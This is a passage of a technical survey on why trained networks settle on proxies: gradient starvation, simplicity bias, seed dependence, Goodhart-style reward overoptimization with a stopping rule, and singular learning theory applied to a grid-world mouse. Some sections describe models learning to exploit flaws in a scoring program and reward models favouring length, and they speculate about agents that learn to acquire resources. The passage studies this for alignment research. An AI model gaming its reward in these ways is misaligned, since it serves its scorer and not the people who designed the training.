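Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, explain how learning one feature can block learning another. The cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers use, produces almost no gradient from an example that the network already classifies confidently. Once the network can do this using a feature it learned quickly, the example contributes little to learning slower features. (The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where it describes common features hindering the learning of rare ones.) In a small test, a network used a gap between two classes to separate them along one axis and ignored the other axis. Training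 for longer, adding weight decay (a ridge penalty on the weights) and changing the optimizer didn't help, but penalizing the network's outputs did.

More training fixes the two-feature model but not this network, because the two-feature model keeps making errors in 1% of cases. If the features always agreed, as they did in the original CoinRun experiment, the model's weights would converge to (0.2, 0.4) and it would follow the proxy however long it trained.

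Brown and Young observed a related effect in reinforcement learning. When the goal objects in their two training stages shared a feature, such as a shape, the agent valued the second object's new feature much less than it would have otherwise. Reversing the two stages could change the final preferences considerably. Still, a single score per object correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in 89.7% of held-out pairings. Preferences that training never rewarded directly can therefore be largely consistent and still depend on what the agent learned first.

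The optimizer also affects the order in which a network learns features. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a newer optimizer that learns different features at more equal speeds. The networks had to recognize digits in images that also contained a misleading pixel. Gradient descent learned the digit better when the pixel was faint, and Muon learned it better when the pixel was bright. The two-feature model suggests that equal speeds can help because an optimizer that fitted both eigendirections at the same rate would keep the weights proportional to (1, 0), and the model would never follow the proxy.

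### How much data the intended goal costs

Running out of data can have the same effect as running out of time. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training labels. The description has two parts: the rule itself, of length L bits, and corrections to the rule's predictions, which cost D bits per example. With N examples, the total is L + ND. A longer but more accurate rule wins once

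N > (L_long − L_short)/(D_short − D_long).

Suppose the proxy is wrong in 1% of cases. Correcting it costs about 0.081 bits per example, so an intended rule that takes 1,000 more bits to describe, and needs no corrections, wins after about 12,400 examples. If the proxy is wrong in 0.1% of cases, that number rises to about 88,000. Marty and colleagues estimate a rule's length from how many examples a network needs to learn it, which ties simplicity to speed of learning. (The local learning coefficient measures complexity in another way, from the geometry around a solution.)

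They tested the theory on images of digits, where the task was to say whether the digit was below or above 5. Each digit had a colour that often matched the answer, and each image had a small watermark. In one version, the digit was the best guide to the answer, but networks trained on little data used the colour instead. In another, the watermark was the best guide, but using it meant memorizing many patterns that would be useless in a new environment. In that version, networks relied on the digit when trained on an intermediate amount of data and on the watermark when trained on more. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed points at which networks switched from one feature to another had a correlation of 0.976.

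More data can first rule out a simple proxy and later make a complicated one worth learning. The theory predicts sharp switches between features, but the networks switched gradually and used both features near the switching point. The predictions cover only cases where the candidate rules use separate features, and the experiments used supervised learning.

### Solutions that appear and then vanish

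In the two-feature model, the goal's weight only rises. Some networks instead learn a general solution, use it for a while and then lose it. The best-studied case is in-context learning, a language model's ability to work out a task from examples in its input.

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to label handwritten characters. Each input contained two characters with their labels, then a third character to label, which always belonged to the same class as one of the first two. The network could get the right answer in training either by finding the matching character and copying its label or by memorizing each class's label, which stayed the same throughout training.

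The researchers swapped the two labels in the input to see which method a network was using. Early in training, the network copied the label next to the matching character. After about 20 million training sequences, it gave the label it had memorized for that class, but only if that label was in the input. For a long stretch in between, it had both methods. A test on ordinary training sequences would not have revealed the change.

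The two methods shared parts of the network, and the second layer did much the same job throughout while the first layer changed what it passed on. In this setup, in-context learning emerged quickly only because the other method was slowly forming at the same time. When the researchers made the character to be labelled identical to its match in the input, in-context learning persisted.

*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) finds a similar slow decline in a simpler classification task. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reviews possible explanations, including that in-context learning is at first more accurate for rare classes. It also describes the opposite order, called grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and much later learns a general rule. A mid-training checkpoint can therefore follow a different rule from the final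 network, and can generalize better or worse.

### Same training, different goals

Changing only the random seed can also change which feature a network follows. Langosco and colleagues had trained a network to reach a yellow line in a maze, and it then preferred a yellow gem to a red line. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) built a smaller version of that maze and trained 100 agents in it for 10 million steps each, enough for all to converge. The seed determined each network's starting weights and the training mazes.

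Most agents again preferred the yellow gem to the red line. When the researchers made the line green, many agents preferred the line, probably because yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green. An agent that had learned to detect yellow through the green channel would also go for a green line, while one that used the red channel would not. Which channel an agent used was arbitrary. On a black background, agents split about evenly between a red line and a green one. The apparent bias towards colour over shape, or the reverse, therefore resulted partly from how images encode colour.

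In another batch of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A developer who tested only a few training runs would probably never see such an agent.

Language models show the same dependence on the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to turn statements into questions. The question examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a superficial word-order rule, while other sentences in the data gave hints about which rule to use. When 90% of the hints favoured the grammatical rule, most of the six-layer models trained across 80 seeds applied it to every test sentence, but some applied the word-order rule to every one. Most three-layer models applied the grammatical rule to about 70% of test sentences and followed neither rule consistently,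 because they lacked the capacity. Underfitting can leave a network with no clear goal, unlike the ridge model, which reliably pursues the proxy.

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, found that accuracy on familiar sentences in this task is stable over training and the same for every seed. Accuracy on unfamiliar sentences is often unstable during training, and it stabilizes only in runs that commit fully to one rule. A developer would normally watch accuracy on familiar sentences, and so would learn little about whether a run has committed to a rule, or to which one.

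### When the reward is wrong

So far the training signal has been correct. Now suppose that the designer of the two-feature model wants it to follow p, the larger feature, and that the scoring program wrongly rewards following g in 1% of cases. Before t = 14.7 the model does what the designer wants in every case, and after that it learns to reproduce the scoring program's mistakes. Stopping early now helps, although the data and the loss curve are the same as before and only the designer's goal has changed.

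People often call this pattern Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. When people optimize a measure that only approximates what they want, the outcome at first improves and then gets worse. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how this happens in chatbots. Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the chatbot to score highly on it. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the chatbot becomes less useful.

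*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric explanation. It describes a policy by its occupancy measure η, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's expected return is the sum of each frequency times the corresponding reward. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of occupancy measures, and a policy's return depends on how far its occupancy measure lies in that direction. The possible occupancy measures fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are the occupancy measures of policies that never randomize.

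For a single pull in the three-armed bandit, the occupancy measure is the three arms' probabilities, and the polytope is a triangle with one corner per arm. Suppose the training rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0, as before, but the designer's intended rewards are 0.8, 1 and 0. Training begins at the centre of the triangle, where all arms are equally likely, and moves in the direction that raises the training reward fastest. It reaches an edge when the third arm's probability falls to zero, leaving 53% on the first arm and 47% on the second. By then the intended return has risen from 0.60 to 0.89. From there training can only move along the edge towards the first arm, which raises the training reward slightly but lowers the intended return to 0.80.

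The harm begins at the boundary of the polytope because training can no longer move straight in the direction of the training reward. In larger problems, training reaches one face after another. At each face it turns further from that direction, and each turn can take it away from the intended reward.

The same thing happens with Boltzmann-rational agents in this bandit. Their intended return peaks at about 0.87 near β = 5 and falls as they make fewer mistakes. Karwowski and colleagues experimented with agents like these and with agents that have an entropy bonus. They varied the strength of the regularization instead of interrupting a training run. They tested 30,400 combinations of random environments, rewards and approximations to those rewards, and the intended return rose and then fell in 19.3% of them.

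### A rule for stopping

Karwowski and colleagues turn this geometry into a stopping rule. They measure how wrong a training reward can be by the largest possible angle θ between it and the intended reward, ignoring differences that don't affect how the rewards rank policies. If training moves straight in the direction of its own reward, every reward within θ of it improves, provided θ is below 90°. If training moves at an angle φ to its reward, some reward within θ gets worse as soon as φ + θ exceeds 90°. The rule is therefore to stop before the first update from π_i to π_(i+1) for which

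[J(π_(i+1)) − J(π_i)] / ‖η_(i+1) − η_i‖ < sin θ · ‖MR‖.

The left-hand side is the gain in training return per unit of distance moved. MR is the part of the training reward that lies within the space of possible occupancy measures, and ‖MR‖ is its length. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the wrong way round for its loop, but the theorem has it right.)

In the bandit, the angle between the two rewards is about 16°, so the threshold is 0.216. On the way to the edge, training gains 0.779 per unit of distance. Along the edge it would gain only 0.071, so the rule stops training when it reaches the edge, with an intended return of 0.89.

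The rule guarantees that no step before the stop makes the policy worse under any reward within θ of the training reward. If the gain per unit of distance also keeps shrinking during training, as it does for steepest ascent, the stopping point has the best worst-case performance over these rewards of any policy along the path. Otherwise, the rule may stop at a worse point than necessary, but the guarantee still holds.

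To use the rule, a developer has to know θ, or at least an upper bound on it. A developer who wrongly thought the rewards in the bandit were within 5° of each other would let training continue to the first arm, and the guarantee would no longer hold. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from how the reward was learned, or from some direct evaluations of the intended reward by experts. The rule also uses occupancy measures, which are easy to compute in a small environment. In a large one, a developer would have to estimate them from sampled episodes, which can take a lot of computation and give noisy results.

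Even with the right θ, the rule can give up a lot of return, because it guards against every reward within that angle and only one of them is the intended one. Suppose the intended rewards in the bandit were 1, 0.7 and 0, which is about 12° from the training reward. Full training would then be best, with a return of 1, while the rule would stop at 0.86. In the experiments, the rule prevented the decline in every case, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the intended return on average, depending on the environment. Losses varied widely around these averages. The typical loss was close to zero in randomly generated environments and over 40% on a grid with a cliff to avoid.

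The rule sometimes gave a higher return than full training. A line fitted to the cases with a decline suggests that the rule does as well as full training when full training would have lost about a fifth of the range of possible returns, though individual cases vary widely. The rule is therefore most useful when a decline would be serious enough to justify giving up some return in cases where return would not have declined.

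*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results showing that whether a serious decline occurs depends on the distribution of the reward's errors. As extreme errors become more common relative to extreme values of the real goal, selecting hard for a high measured reward first stops helping and then does harm, because the highest scores increasingly come from errors. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study an agent that knows its environment and fully optimizes a fixed reward for outcomes. Under their assumptions, the result is catastrophic unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount gives results that are both safe and valuable. Stopping training early is one way to limit capabilities, but it limits them unevenly,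 and the network may already be very good at whatever it learned first.

### When stopping early hurts and when it helps

Stopping early hurts when the reward is correct and the intended goal takes longer to learn than the proxy. In that case, nearly all the evidence that distinguishes the two is in the last few percent of the training return. Stopping early helps when the reward is wrong in a way that takes longer to learn than the intended behaviour, such as a rare, hard-to-exploit flaw in a scoring program. It can also help with a correct reward if longer training would replace a general solution with memorized answers.

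A single run can go through more than one of these stages. A network might first follow a simple proxy, then the intended goal, and later learn to exploit flaws in the scoring program. The best checkpoint would then be in the middle, just as the digit classifiers relied on the digit at intermediate amounts of data. Such a checkpoint may not exist, because the network might find the flaws before it learns the goal.

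A developer can't tell from the training return which stage a network has reached. As in CoinRun, finding out requires test situations where the candidate goals call for different actions, with scores that people have checked by hand. At a disagreement rate of 1%, a random sample of a thousand held-out cases contains only about ten such situations. It is better to construct them deliberately, but that requires guessing what the proxy or the flaw might be. The developer would also have to test the network they intend to deploy, because another network trained the same way with a different seed may have learned something else.

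## Why training can settle on simple policies before the optimal one

In the two-feature model, the proxy leads temporarily because gradient descent fits it faster than the other feature. Elliott and colleagues explain similar delays differently, arguing that a simple policy with some regret can be statistically preferable to a complicated policy with none when the learner has seen only a limited number of episodes. Their argument extends singular learning theory to reinforcement learning. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for models that make predictions.

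### Weighing policies by their regret

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a weight to every possible setting of the parameters, and reweights the settings as data arrive. The new weights form the posterior. A predictive model gains weight if it gave the observed data a high probability. A policy doesn't predict its rewards, so Elliott and colleagues borrow a rule from control theory that turns a cost into a probability proportional to e^(−cost). With regret as the cost, the weight of parameters w after n episodes is proportional to

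φ(w) exp(−nG_n(w)),

where φ is the prior and G_n(w) is an estimate of the policy's regret from those episodes. They call the result a generalized posterior.

The episodes usually come from another policy, such as an earlier checkpoint, and the estimate corrects for this. In the maze with two corridors, suppose a mouse that chooses at random takes the long corridor in 50 of 100 episodes, with a regret of 0.139 each time. A policy that takes the long corridor one time in ten would do so a fifth as often, so each of those 50 episodes counts for a fifth. The estimate is 50 × 0.2 × 0.139/100 ≈ 0.014, which is that policy's true regret.

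After 100 episodes, this regret cuts the policy's weight to about 25% of what it would be with no regret, and after 1,000 episodes to about a millionth.

### Simplicity as room to vary

Many settings of a network's parameters produce nearly the same policy, and a kind of policy that takes up more of the parameter space has more total weight. Singular learning theory measures this by how fast the space shrinks as the tolerance gets tighter. Let w* be a local minimum of the regret, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameters whose regret is at most ε higher. For small ε, and apart from a slowly varying factor,

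V(ε) ∝ ε^λ.

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. For example, if the regret is w² for a single parameter w, the values within the tolerance run from −√ε to √ε, so λ = 1/2. If the regret is w⁴, λ = 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the interval is 0.02 wide for w² and 0.2 wide for w⁴.

A smaller λ means the parameters have more room to vary without raising the regret much, and the theory treats such solutions as simpler. If the regret rises quadratically in every direction, λ is half the number of parameters. But a neural network usually has many directions in which its parameters can change with little or no effect, which lowers λ. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, emphasizes that simplicity in this sense means a smaller λ, not fewer parameters.

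### The critical sample size

The free energy of a region of parameter space is minus the logarithm of its total weight, so the posterior prefers regions with low free energy. Near a local minimum with regret G, most of the weight comes from parameters whose extra regret is below about 1/n, since the exponential makes the weight of the others small. These parameters have a volume of about (1/n)^λ. The region's weight is therefore roughly e^(−nG) × n^(−λ), and its free energy is roughly

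nG + λ log n.

Now compare a simple policy with a better but more complex one. Let δG be the extra regret of the simple policy and δλ the extra complexity of the better one. The simple policy has the lower free energy as long as n δG < δλ log n, so the preference switches at a critical sample size n* given by

n*/log n* = δλ/δG.

For example, if δλ = 96, which is close to a difference that Elliott and colleagues estimated in an experiment, and δG = 0.05, then n* is about 19,000 episodes. If δG is 0.005 instead, n* is about 240,000. The switch is abrupt. In the first case, the odds go from about 90 to 1 in favour of the simple policy 100 episodes before n* to about 90 to 1 against it 100 episodes after.

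Since n grows faster than log n, enough data always favours the policy with lower regret. If the two policies differ only in rare situations, δG is proportional to how often those situations occur, and n* grows slightly faster than the inverse of that frequency. The two-feature model follows the proxy for a time that depends on the disagreement rate in almost the same way.

If the policies never differ in training, δG is zero and the simpler policy's advantage grows with the number of episodes n, in proportion to n^δλ. After 10,000 episodes, a difference of 1 in λ gives the simpler policy 10,000 times the weight of the other. Krakovna and Kramar, by contrast, assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any training-compatible goal.

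### A mouse on an open grid

Elliott and colleagues tested these ideas on a simplified version of Cheese in the Corner, with an 11×11 area and no inner walls. The mouse starts in a random cell. The mixing parameter α is the share of episodes in which the cheese is also in a random cell. In the rest, the cheese is in the top-left corner. They trained networks at four values of α from 0.4 to 0.7 and three discount factors from 0.97 to 0.99, with about 25 random seeds for each combination. Each run lasted 5 billion steps.

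The networks improved unevenly, usually keeping one policy for a long time and then switching to another fairly quickly. The table describes the three main phases at α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, where the cheese is in the corner in about 40% of episodes. The regrets are approximate values for a mouse that follows each rule exactly, and the coefficients are averages from 25 networks.

| Phase | Behaviour | Regret | Mean estimated λ |
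|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 0.51 | 30 |
| 2 | Takes a shortest path to the corner, through the cheese if one passes it | 0.37 | 126 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 0 | 328 |

Regret therefore fell in steps while the estimated complexity rose in steps, a pattern that Elliott and colleagues call "opposing staircases". Within the second and third phases, the estimated λ drifted down while the behaviour stayed about the same. They attribute this drift to gradient descent finding simpler ways to represent the same policy.

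Not every network went through all three phases. At γ = 0.99 with α = 0.6 or 0.7, the networks went straight from the first phase to the third. At γ = 0.98 with α = 0.7, only some did. Elliott and colleagues chose the setting in the table because it had the largest share of runs with both transitions, so its clear three-phase pattern is not typical of all twelve settings.

The second phase resembles goal misgeneralization, and Elliott and colleagues point out that the policy would have been misaligned with a designer who wanted the mouse to seek cheese if training had stopped there. But this mouse also does badly in training. It misses the cheese whenever the cheese is below it or to its right, which happens in about 42% of training episodes. A developer would notice this from the training return, whereas the training return of the CoinRun network that ran past the coin had not revealed a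 problem.

### Measuring λ

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a network this large (about 200,000 parameters), so Elliott and colleagues estimate it. They start at a checkpoint and take thousands of small steps, each combining a gradient step towards lower regret, random noise, and a pull back towards the checkpoint. The more the regret rises along the way, the larger the estimate. With their settings, an estimate of 126 means the regret rose by 0.126 on average. If the regret rose quadratically in every direction, λ would be about 100,000, so estimates in the hundreds indicate that moving the parameters in most directions barely changes the regret.

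The estimate of λ might just track regret. Regret has an upper limit, so a bad policy has less room to get worse than a good one, and this alone could make λ seem to rise as training succeeds. Elliott and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that the estimates are a linear function of regret, but this doesn't rule out a curved relationship. In a more convincing check, they repeated the estimates using only episodes with the cheese in the corner. The policies of the second and third phases are both optimal in those episodes, yet the estimate often jumped or changed direction when a network moved from one phase to the other. An earlier version of the paper, with slightly different training settings, gives averages of 103 and 246 for the two phases, with wide variation between runs.

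Estimating λ might therefore be useful in safety testing. A developer whose test levels all had the cheese in the corner would see no change in behaviour between these two phases, but might still see λ change. That change would not show which policy the network had adopted, and the estimates took about five GPU-hours per checkpoint even for this small network.

### Two explanations of an unfinished policy

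Elliott and colleagues hold that an earlier policy can work in a fundamentally different way from a later one, and that a network may stay with the earlier policy because it is the better choice for the amount of data seen so far. They contrast this with what they consider the standard view, in which later policies refine and add to earlier ones, and a network falls short of the optimum because of a flaw in the optimization or a lack of compute.

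The remedy depends on which view is right. If optimization is at fault, a better optimizer could reach the optimal policy from the same episodes. If the simple policy is preferable given those episodes, a perfect Bayesian learner would also keep it, and the developer would need more episodes or a training distribution in which the simple policy does worse.

The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities, because the networks played new episodes before every update, so a longer run gave them both more optimization and more data. A better test would fix the number of episodes and vary how long the network trains on them. If networks still moved to the third phase after enough training on a small fixed set, the delay would have come from optimization.

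Elliott and colleagues also apply the argument to other alignment problems. A reward model trained on human preferences may learn that longer answers are better, because this is simpler than learning what makes an answer good and fits the preference data almost as well. An agent trained in many environments might learn to acquire resources in all of them, because one general habit could be simpler than a separate optimal policy for each environment. The second suggestion is speculative because it requires the general habit to have a smaller λ than the separate policies, which the grid experiment doesn't test.

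### How well the formula fits the grid

The formula poorly predicts when the transitions occur. One example is the move from the first phase to the second at α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98. When the cheese is in the corner, a mouse in the first phase wastes about four steps bumping into walls, which lowers its return by about 0.07. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse reaches it in about 8% of episodes, compared with 29% in the second phase, which lowers its return by about 0.19. Averaged over both kinds of episode, δG is about 0.14. With δλ = 96, the formula gives a critical sample size of about 6,000 episodes.

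Each update used 9,600 episodes, so the transition should have come within the first update. A formula that Elliott and colleagues fitted to their results places it at about 990 updates, or 9.5 million episodes. They treat the link between n and the number of training episodes as an analogy, so this mismatch doesn't refute their account. The posterior can also include a constant β that multiplies the regret, and a β of about 0.001 would make the two numbers agree. But the theory gives no way to calculate β for a network trained by gradient descent, so a developer can't use the theory to decide how long to train.

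The number of episodes, n*, can't be taken literally, because it depends too strongly on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies δG by ten and cuts n* more than tenfold. But the change would hardly affect the actual training, because Elliott and colleagues used the Adam optimizer, which adjusts its steps to the size of the gradient.

The order of the phases is a more serious problem, because it doesn't depend on β. The posterior can favour the second phase only if the second policy overtakes the first before the third overtakes the second. The ratio δλ/δG is about 690 for the first transition and 540 for the second, so the third policy overtakes the second at about 4,600 episodes, while the first is still ahead of the second. The posterior would go straight from the first phase to the third, but 23 of the 25 networks at this setting went through the second phase.

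An earlier paper on a small supervised model, *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), gives the same condition in general form. If gradient descent and the posterior go through the phases in the same order, each transition must reduce the loss by less per unit of added complexity than the one before. In the grid world, the second transition reduces regret by more per unit than the first. Elliott and colleagues tested for a linear relationship across 23 runs and found a difference in this direction.

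This could be an error in the estimates, which vary widely between runs and depend on the sampling settings. The earlier version of the paper gives averages of 31, 107 and 562 at α = 0.68 and γ = 0.975, and with those values the second phase could occur. The constant terms that the free energy formula omits could also matter, though at the setting in the table they would have to offset a difference of more than 100.

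At γ = 0.98, the fitted formula puts the transition between the first two phases later when α is larger, at about 850 updates for α = 0.4 and 990 for α = 0.6. This is also the opposite of what the regret gap would suggest, because a larger α increases the gap and should make the transition come sooner. A plausible explanation is that the network first learns to stop bumping into walls, mostly from episodes with the cheese in the corner, and a larger α means fewer of those episodes. If so, the timing depends on what the network can learn from the gradient at each point in training, and not only on how the finished policies compare.

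### The conditions of the theorem

Elliott and colleagues prove their version of the free energy formula under several conditions. The most restrictive is that near the optimal policies, no episode's return may exceed the best expected return from its starting state. This holds if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy. It fails if, for example, the best action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise, because episodes that receive 1 then have negative regret. Random variation in the total regret of n episodes can grow like √n, which is faster than the log n term that measures complexity. They say new techniques will be needed to go much beyond the deterministic case.

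Their network doesn't exactly meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires the policy to depend on the parameters through analytic functions, which are smooth everywhere, but the network uses ReLU units, which have a kink at zero. Like the mouse with one parameter, the network can't represent an exactly optimal policy. These differences may not matter, since smooth functions can approximate ReLU closely and a trained network can make bad actions very rare.

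More importantly, the early phases may not be local minima, although the formula assumes they are. A mouse in the first phase could lower its regret by moving left slightly more often when it is against the top wall. Some small change to the network's parameters probably has this effect, and if so, the first phase isn't a local minimum. It may instead be a saddle point, where the regret is flat to a first approximation but falls in some directions. When Elliott and colleagues chose the settings for estimating λ, they had to avoid cases where the noisy steps often led to a better policy than the checkpoint's, which shouldn't happen near a true minimum.

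### From the posterior to gradient descent

Even if all these conditions held, the theorem would describe a Bayesian learner, whereas gradient descent follows one path through the parameters and doesn't compare the total weight of distant regions. Elliott and colleagues connect the two by showing that the gradient of their regret estimate gives a standard policy gradient update, but they describe the exact relationship as an open problem.

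Some results narrow the gap. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) finds that, among parameters that all minimize the loss, adding noise to gradient descent pushes the network towards those that can move in more directions without changing the loss. This supports the idea that training tends towards simpler solutions when several fit equally well, as when the cheese is always in the corner. It doesn't yet support the idea that training can favour a simpler solution with higher regret, because it covers only sets of parameters with the same loss. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) uses estimates of λ to relate the random motion of gradient descent to the posterior.

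In practice, researchers usually make a weaker assumption. They treat the region around each checkpoint as a small Bayesian model, with a prior that keeps samples close to the checkpoint, as *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes. This is enough to estimate λ for a checkpoint, but not to explain why training reached it.

Another theory explains the steps without a posterior. When a network starts with very small weights, gradient descent can move from one saddle point to the next, with long plateaus in the loss near each one and sharp drops in between. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), the network also seems to become more complex with each move. Mathematicians have proved this for linear networks and some two-layer ones, but not for the full course of training in deeper networks. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with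 Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) explains that in larger and more complex settings, the sequence of saddle points becomes mixed up with noise and other high-dimensional effects.

Both theories predict plateaus, sudden improvement and rising complexity, so we can't tell which is right from the opposing staircases alone. The saddle-point theory fits the grid results better in one respect, since a network can spend a long time near a saddle point even if the posterior wouldn't concentrate there with any amount of data. On this theory, the second phase would be a delay on the way to the optimum, which is closer to the standard view.

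The experiment also can't separate simplicity from frequency, the alternative that *Position* raises, because the corner is by far the most common place for the cheese. One way to separate them would be to put the cheese most often in a cell near the middle, since the rule for reaching that cell would be less simple than "up or left".

### Stages in other systems

Even an ideal Bayesian learner does not always learn in sharp stages. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) studies networks that learn optimally from n examples. They learn features one after another as n grows, but whether they learn each one suddenly depends on the function that their units compute. For a single feature, some functions give a sudden jump, the absolute value gives a gradual transition, and ReLU gives no transition.

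A smooth learning curve can also hide sharp changes. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) studies a small model of how language models learn to reason and finds that a slow stage of seemingly gradual progress consists of many separate jumps, each on a different problem. If large networks train this way, a network might switch from a proxy to the intended goal in some kinds of situation long before others, while its average return showed only steady improvement.

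*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses the same theory to predict that a training example's influence on a supervised network rises and falls during training and peaks at the transitions. If so, the same number of distinguishing levels could have much more effect near a transition than in the middle of a plateau.

*Patterning* (2026), which shares an author with the grid-world paper, proposes using such measurements to prevent goal misgeneralization. A developer would measure how each training sample affects the complexity of "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese", then give more weight to the samples that favour going to the cheese. Unlike training with a regret-maximizing adversary, this requires the developer to know both candidate policies in advance. It also assumes that complexity in the Bayesian sense influences what gradient descent learns, which is the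 still unproved part of the theory.

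## How far reinforcement learning gets with finite compute

A network can also stay with a poor policy because it hardly ever tries a better one. Policy gradient reinforces only what the current policy does, so a rare action becomes common slowly, however good it is. We can calculate the delay exactly for a two-armed bandit.

### Two arms

Let p be the probability of the better arm and Δ the difference between the two rewards. As with the three-armed learner, each arm has one logit, which changes at the rate p_a(R_a − J), where J is the expected reward. The better arm pays (1 − p)Δ more than J, and the worse arm pays pΔ less. The better arm's logit therefore rises at p(1 − p)Δ while the other falls at the same rate, and the gap z between them grows at

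dz/dt = 2p(1 − p)Δ.

Since p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), integrating gives the time T that the better arm needs to get from a low starting probability p₀ to one half:

T = (1/2Δ) × [(1 − p₀)/p₀ − p₀/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)].

With Δ = 0.1, an arm that starts at probability 0.01 takes about 540 time units to reach one half, and one that starts at 0.001 takes about 5,060. The first term dominates, so T is roughly 1/(2Δp₀). At a step size of 0.1, a time unit is ten updates, so the second delay is about 50,000 updates. Training is also slow at the end. By symmetry, going from one half to 0.99 takes another 540 units, and after that the regret falls only as 1/(2t).

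The delay is longer when the choice comes up rarely. If it comes up in one episode out of a hundred, and its logits affect nothing else, the gradient is a hundredth as large and the delay grows from 540 units to 54,000. A mouse that always heads for the corner is in this position if the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of its levels. In a real network the logits share parameters, so learning in other situations may shorten or lengthen the delay.

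The calculation uses exact gradients, but estimating them from samples doesn't remove the problem. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that a learner estimating its gradient from its own pulls still converges on average. In the worst case, the learner plateaus for a time inversely proportional to the best arm's starting probability.

With a third arm, the probability of choosing the best arm can fall before it rises. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) compares two starting policies in a bandit with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Both put 94% of their probability on the worst arm. One puts 5% on the best arm and 1% on the second best, and the other swaps these two shares, so their expected rewards are almost the same (0.153 and 0.149). The first policy gets close to the optimum within 100 updates, while the other shifts to the second-best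 arm and needs more than 7,000 updates to leave it.

Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, explain how a policy can get trapped pulling the second-best arm. The worst arm lowers the average reward below that of the second-best arm. Because the policy pulls the second-best arm so often, that arm's logit grows faster than the best arm's. They propose a modified gradient that gives little weight to actions that are both rare and worse than average, and they prove that it escapes the trap much faster when every action has its own logit. They also give a counterexample in which their method settles on a suboptimal policy because different situations share parameters.

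Ordinary policy gradient can also fail when actions share parameters. In an example from *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025), the best arm never becomes more than 5% as likely to be chosen as one of the other arms, however long training lasts.

### When one decision has to wait for another

These delays come from an unlucky start. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, prove that an even start is no guarantee of speed when decisions depend on one another. Their learner has a separate logit for every action in every state, computes exact gradients, and begins with all actions equally likely. Episodes start equally often in every state. For any discount factor γ above 0.96, any step size η below (1 − γ)²/5 and any large enough number of states |S|, there is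 an environment with at most three actions per state in which the learner needs at least

(c₁/η) × |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

updates before its average regret falls to 0.07. Here c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, and rewards lie between −1 and 1.

The environment is built around a chain of states. In each one, the agent can take a reward of about a half and stop, or move on towards a reward close to 1 at the end of the chain. A third action gives about a half and has a small chance of skipping ahead. At first the agent acts badly in the later states, so moving on is worth less than stopping, and the gradient makes the agent move on less often. By the time the agent has learned to act well in those states, moving on has become so rare that the behaviour takes a very long time to recover, as in the two-armed bandit.

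Each state takes at least as long as the time needed by the state two places nearer the end, raised to the power 1.5, up to a constant factor. Ignoring the constant, if one state takes 100 updates, the states two, four, six and eight places further from the end take at least about 1,000, 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

This result is for a contrived worst case, in which the number of states has to be at least a constant times (1 − γ)^(−6), or a trillion times that constant at γ = 0.99. The result also depends on the algorithm. Natural policy gradient, which rescales each update by how much it changes the policy, needs a number of updates that doesn't depend on the number of states. Li and colleagues note that this method underlies popular algorithms such as PPO. Their theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee that plain policy gradient will get near the optimum in a feasible run,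 but it gives little information about how long a typical run takes.

Throughout the delay, the agent takes the smaller, immediate payoff. An observer who inferred its goals by assuming it was optimal would conclude that it cares little about the future, although training used a discount factor close to 1.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

The gradient is also weak when the actions a policy is likely to take all get about the same reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, for chatbots trained on a reward model's scores. They define reward variance as the variance of these scores over the current policy's answers to a prompt. In the two-armed bandit, this variance is p(1 − p)Δ², so the logit gap grows at 2/Δ times the reward variance.

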